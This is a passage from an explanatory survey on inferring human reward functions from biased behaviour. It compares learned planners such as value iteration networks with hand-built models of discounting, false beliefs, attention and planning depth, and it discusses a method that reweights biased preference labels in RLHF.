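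On dry ground, nobody slips and everyone takes the edge, so the network would infer a small penalty for all of them. A planner that models the ground as dry predicts the edge whatever the penalty is, so the walk gives no evidence about its size. If the true penalty is 10 and a machine later uses the small inferred one on wet ground, it takes the edge and loses 5 on average when it could have lost 1.

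Once the observer has a correct reward function, a change in the world matters much less. Schwarzer and colleagues note that a machine can learn a new policy for the inferred reward when the dynamics change, which it couldn't do if it had only learned to predict the person's intended actions. The direct method shares this advantage with the planner. The planner has a distinct benefit when the person's behaviour is recorded under new conditions and the observer has no known rewards from those conditions.

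A planner provides that benefit only if it takes the new conditions into account. The 2019 value iteration network stored a single set of slip probabilities, so on dry ground it would misinterpret the walk along the edge much as the direct method does. An exact planner with a fitted bias could use the new probabilities.

None of these experiments tested reward inference in environments that differed substantially from the training ones. The gridworld methods all inferred rewards on new maps, but those maps came from the same generator as the training maps, with the same size, number of rewards and chance of slipping. The 2019 test with rearranged walls scored only the predicted moves, not the inferred rewards. The robot tasks of Schwarzer and colleagues varied only in their goals and starting positions.

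Both methods could perform worse on larger maps. Nardelli and colleagues found that a value iteration network's penalty for hitting walls can be too small on such maps, and a U-Net trained on one size of map may miss patterns that spread over a larger one. If the person has different biases in a different kind of task, neither the learned planner nor the learned mapping from behaviour to reward applies.

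Researchers could easily test in simulation how both methods handle a change in the environment. They could train them where moves slip 20 percent of the time, then have them infer rewards from the same demonstrators where moves never slip. If a planner that takes the slip probability as input still identified the best square and the direct method did not, that would be a good reason to do the extra work of learning a planner.

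## Planners with only a few trainable parts

Researchers can also write most of a planner by hand and fit only a few quantities. Shah and colleagues recommended something like this in 2019, concluding that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need a middle ground between flexible learning and what researchers already know about human biases. They did not build such a planner, but others had already started building them.

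Shah finished the work more than a year before the paper appeared in 2019, and was much less enthusiastic about it by then. It had been a step towards a program that infers everything people value and then maximises it. Shah now had little hope for that plan, and preferred systems that start with an adequate understanding of what people want and keep learning while they act. Shah had also become sceptical of methods that need a particular structure, such as a world model fed into a planning network. Shah thought the learned planner was unlikely to be useful soon, and expected better near-term results from models of specific biases or from extra information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations.

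### Discounting and false beliefs

Evans and colleagues write the planner as a short program with five unknowns: the person's utilities, their beliefs about the world, their discount rate k, how noisy their choices are (α), and whether they are a naive discounter, a sophisticated one or not a discounter at all. An action taken after a delay of d steps is worth

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

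and the person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(α EU(s, a, 0)). The two kinds of discounter differ only in how they predict their own next action a′: the naive one uses a delay of d + 1, and the sophisticated one a delay of 0. A value iteration network (VIN) has no room for this distinction, but here it takes one changed argument in the program.

The observer gives each unknown a uniform prior, divides the continuous ones into a grid, and computes the probability of every combination of values given the person's moves.

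A change of mind can be evidence of a bias without settling how strong the bias is. For example, a person sets off for a cafe nine steps away. After five steps, when a donut shop is one step away and the cafe is still four, they go into the donut shop instead. If k = 1, setting off for the cafe means that cafe/10 is more than donut/7, and going into the donut shop means that donut/2 is more than cafe/5. The cafe is therefore worth between 1.4 and 2.5 times as much as the donuts. If k = 0.2, the range is 1.3 to 1.5. Without hyperbolic discounting, only noise or some other factor, such as a false belief, can explain the walk.

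Evans and colleagues also gave their model three episodes in which someone chose donuts twice and the cafe once. It assigned a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the cafe, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54 percent chose the cafe, which is hardly distinguishable from an even split given the margin of 7 points.

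Another experiment gave clearer support. After seeing two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, 120 people rated explanations of a new walk, and they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest. Without that background, people more often proposed a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a nearer donut shop was open. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation.

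The researchers used human judgement as the standard, so none of this tested whether the method recovers a true reward. A program that matches human judgement could share any mistake that people commonly make about one another. The researchers list finding an alternative standard as a priority.

### When the right form is still not enough

In the paper with the gym example, Skalse and Abate prove that when a person discounts in any way other than exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information about the reward to identify the optimal policy. This holds even if the observer has unlimited data and the right model of the person.

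For example, someone with k = 1 might pay 1 now for a package that nobody can cancel, with two later stages. The package could be a fitness course with the same rewards as the gym membership, −16 and then 30, or a party with rewards of 12 and then −12. When the person pays, the course is worth 1, as before, and the party is also worth −1 + 12/2 − 12/3 = 1. The person is equally likely to buy in both cases, so an observer can't infer from the purchase which reward function is right, even though the undiscounted total is 13 for the course and −1 for the party.

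An exponential discounter leaves a similar ambiguity, but it does less harm. If two packages cost the same and are worth the same to an exponential discounter now, their remaining stages are also worth the same at the next step. For the hyperbolic discounter, the rest of the course is then worth −1 and the rest of the party 12 − 12/2 = 6. A chance to cancel after paying would let the observer tell the two apart, but more purchases of the same kind would not.

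Skalse and Abate's result also covers people with a fixed planning horizon, like the short-sighted person in the corridor.

### Mistaken beliefs about what actions do

People may also plan sensibly but with wrong beliefs about how their actions work. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) fits those beliefs on tasks with known rewards, then holds them fixed while inferring rewards in new tasks. The known-rewards procedure of Shah and colleagues uses the same order, but in Reddy and colleagues' method the planning follows from an equation, so only the beliefs about transitions need fitting.

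The method gives each known task i its own table or network of Q values, while all tasks share one set of believed transitions. It minimises

− Σ_i Σ log π_i(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ_i Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The first term makes the observed actions likely. In the second, δ_i is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, computed with the believed transitions and the known rewards of task i. The constant ρ sets the weight on these gaps. Optimizing both terms together favors beliefs under which the person's choices make sense.

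A single known task isn't enough, because the method could conclude that the person expects every action to lead to the best possible next state. Several tasks with different goals rule this out. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting the beliefs so that each action must lead to a state that some real action could reach. In a simulated gridworld, the fitted beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the restriction helped when the beliefs were close to the truth.

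Reddy and colleagues tested whether they could recover a true reward, but only in simulation. In a gridworld where the demonstrator had false beliefs about its moves, a standard method that assumed these beliefs were correct failed to learn the reward. The same method recovered accurate rewards when it used the fitted beliefs. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together beat a random policy but did much worse than fitting the beliefs first. Reddy and colleagues say that their algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but that this usually makes the demonstrator's beliefs too hard to learn.

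Their study with people instead tested whether a player's inferred beliefs could be used to help them play. Twelve participants played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites as the known tasks. The researchers described each player's beliefs with up to seven physical settings, including engine power and game speed, and found that players acted as if the game ran slower than it did. An assistant then estimated where each player expected a key press to take the craft and chose the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. Players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

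This is good evidence that the fitted beliefs were useful, but not that the players actually held them. A player who understood the physics perfectly but reacted late might also look like someone who expected a slower game, because the model has no setting for reaction time and could only fit the delay as a belief about physics. The study also didn't infer anyone's reward function.

Reddy and colleagues assume that the person's beliefs stay the same while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* instead assumes that the person improves, with either their average shortfall shrinking towards zero or their choices approaching those of a Boltzmann-rational planner. The paper proves guarantees for several inference methods in these settings and shows where no guarantee is possible.

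In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) infer beliefs and rewards together from people's ratings of a robot, without needing known rewards. In their example, a robot vacuum avoids hardwood because it gets stuck there. A user who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for skipping the living room, and an observer who assumes the user understands the robot misreads the rating.

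Gong and Zhang tested whether their method could recover the true reward in a 7×7 grid when a simulated rater held false beliefs, such as that the effects of "up" and "down" were swapped. It did so better than methods that assumed correct beliefs, and better than a version of the joint method that Reddy and colleagues had found inadequate. They also ran a user study in which a robot's appearance misled people about what it could do. They report recovering people's true preferences, while methods that ignored the false beliefs could infer completely reversed preferences.

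This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because Gong and Zhang assume that people rate behaviour against the plan that would be best under their beliefs, and they put priors on both beliefs and rewards. Their planner only loosely fits the description "a few trainable parts", since with 49 cells and four actions, the beliefs consist of 196 probability distributions over next cells.

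### Objects that people overlook

Banerjee and colleagues need only three numbers to describe a driver on their small grid: how strongly the driver tends to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars. Before setting off, the driver settles on a set C of objects to consider, with probability

P(C | s) ∝ exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σ_j λ_j n_j(C) )

V is the reward the driver would really earn, on average, by planning as if only the objects in C existed. The term |C| is a penalty of 1 for each object considered. The last term is the bias, where n_j is the number of objects of type j in C and λ_j is the fitted weight for that type.

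The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with weights between −50 and 50, and recorded 125 trajectories from each, five in each of 25 scenes. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well from these trajectories, but the weight for parked cars poorly. Banerjee and colleagues explain that when an oversight would carry a very large penalty, the penalty outweighs the bias.

If overlooking a parked car means hitting it, the driver loses 100 for the crash and misses the 100 for reaching the goal. Noticing it is then worth 200 minus the charge of 1. Adding a bias between −50 and 50 gives log-odds between 149 and 249, so every driver notices the car and the driving reveals nothing about the weight. A driver who overlooks a cone loses only 10, so the log-odds run from −41 to 59, and the weight determines whether the driver notices it. A parked car far from the route also reveals nothing about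 the weight, because noticing it doesn't change the driving.

These experiments tested whether a bias could be recovered when the reward was known. Inferring both together would be harder, but one result suggests that behaviour can help to distinguish them. Banerjee and colleagues took 100 trajectories from a driver who tended to ignore ice, and tried to explain them with an extra reward for driving on ice, adjustable noise and an adjustable discount factor. The best-fitting model was noisier than the real driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. It also crossed only one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often. The team tried only two kinds of extra reward, so a richer reward function might have fitted better.

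The next experiment used a realistic simulator, with ten scenes from recorded traffic and 215 simulated drivers. A different set of three weights described which other vehicles a driver tended to notice, based on their relative motion. Eighty trajectories per driver, or 12 minutes of driving, were enough to recover the weights reliably. By comparison, the 7,000 policies in the known-rewards procedure would take a person hundreds of hours. However, the simulated drivers were an easy test because they followed exactly the model that the method fitted.

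### Planning depth that changes with the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses only behaviour from real people. (A different group replaced the optimal demonstrator with limits on suboptimality.) In one game, 52 participants crossed busy roads on foot, and in the other, 47 overtook cars on a three-lane highway. The model gives each participant one reward function and four planning depths: 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for the pedestrian, and 12, 16, 20 and 24 for the driver.

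Training has two stages. First, a classifier learns to tell the participant's moves from the model's, and its score for each move serves as the reward. Four policies, one per depth, learn by trial and error to earn that reward. Kim and colleagues then freeze the policies and fit a small network that mixes them:

π(a | s) = Σ_h p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

Here p(h | s) is the weight of planning depth h in situation s, so the model can represent the same person as looking two steps ahead in traffic and ten on the pavement.

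Each of these policies adds up rewards over h steps, its depth, and uses a learned estimate for the rest. The depth sets how much the policy relies on rewards it has received rather than on the estimate. Kim and colleagues describe depth as a proxy for foresight, and they show that if the estimate were perfect, every depth would give the same training signal on average. "Depth" therefore means something weaker here than it did for the short-sighted person in the corridor, who gave no value to anything beyond the third step.

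On episodes held out from training, the models' most likely action matched the participant's this often:

| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, no limit on depth | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One depth throughout | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Direct imitation, no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

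Letting the depth vary within an episode helped in both games, but direct imitation still predicted individual moves better. On the highway, participants left the controls alone about 79 percent of the time, so a program that always predicted "do nothing" would also have beaten the full model. The full model came slightly closer than direct imitation to reproducing how episodes ended.

The order of training mattered too. When Kim and colleagues fitted the mixture during reward learning instead of afterwards, accuracy in the pedestrian game fell from 0.768 to 0.726 with one design of the mixing network and from 0.767 to 0.719 with another. These figures are higher than those in the table because they include episodes used in training. The researchers suggest that a changing mixture also changes the signal from which the policies learn. Reddy and colleagues found a different benefit of separate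 stages, since their first stage had known rewards to learn from.

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether they could recover a true reward. They describe the inferred reward as a summary of each participant's values within one game, and don't treat it as the truth or apply it where the dynamics differ. The policies learned from this inferred reward plus fixed rewards and penalties for some endings, such as a collision.

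They did compare it with the reward from the standard method. The average correlation was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far below the correlation between repeated runs of a single method. Changing the assumed planner therefore had little effect on the inferred reward. That could mean the reward is robust, or that both methods share the same error.

The fitted depths correlated weakly with answers to personality questionnaires. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less, with a correlation of −0.30. Controlling for game scores weakened this to −0.23, which was not statistically significant. In the highway game, more impulsive drivers changed depth more when they came up behind another car, but this measure was inconsistent between training runs.

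### The bias that the form leaves out

Each of these planners can represent something that a VIN handles badly or not at all, and each has gaps of its own:

| Planner | Advantage over a VIN | Examples of what it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Exact hyperbolic discounting, and false beliefs about particular places | A short planning horizon |
| Reddy and colleagues | Beliefs about actions that can differ from place to place | Changes of mind caused by discounting |
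| Banerjee and colleagues | Attention that depends on what an oversight would cost | Attention that shifts during a trip |
| Kim and colleagues | Planning depth that depends on the situation | False beliefs about the world |

A VIN can at least approximate many biases that nobody has named. In a planner with a fixed form, the effects of an omitted bias have to show up as noise, as a preference, or as more of the bias that the planner does include.

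This can fail badly, as the corridor shows. The observer now assumes that the person plans twenty steps ahead with hyperbolic discounting, and fits k. Going left from cell 2 implies that the right end is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the left if k = 1, and at most about 1.7 times for any k. Going right from cell 3 implies that the right end is worth at least as much as the left. Hyperbolic discounting is a well-documented human bias, but this person has a different one, so the true ratio of ten is far outside the inferred range even though the model fits both choices perfectly.

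Known rewards would expose the mistake. If the observer knows that the ends are worth 1 and 10, no value of k makes going left from cell 2 the better plan. The model has to call the step an accident every morning, which is a sign that something is missing. A VIN trained on the same task could match the person's moves by shrinking its kernel weights. It would still have the wrong bias, but in this corridor it would no longer mistake the step left for a preference. **A rigid planner is more likely to fail visibly, provided that the observer has some tasks in which failure can show.**

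Another option is to give suspicious choices less weight without modelling what caused them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this for chatbots that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the reliability constant β for that choice becomes

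β = 1 / (1 + exp(−c(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and c sets how sharply β falls around it. With t = 0.5 and c = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Horter and colleagues tested this on questions with known best answers, using simulated choices in which biased answers outnumbered good ones by three to one. The resulting chatbots preferred the unbiased answer significantly more often than those trained without the adjustment.

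This method doesn't require a model of how a bias works, but it discards the information in biased choices. The walker's turn into the donut shop narrowed the value of the cafe to a range, and an observer who ignored that walk would lose this information. The judge also has to recognise the bias from the choice itself. In the corridor, going left is a mistake only if the right end is worth enough more than the left, which is what the observer is trying to find out.

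A planner could regain some flexibility without being fully trainable. Banerjee and colleagues propose learning the attention biases themselves when behavioural data are plentiful and researchers know little about the setting. Shah and colleagues suggest learning a prior over planners from many tasks. If the data came from many people, an observer could use this prior to judge which errors are common before meeting a new person, and still infer rarer ones if the evidence is strong enough.
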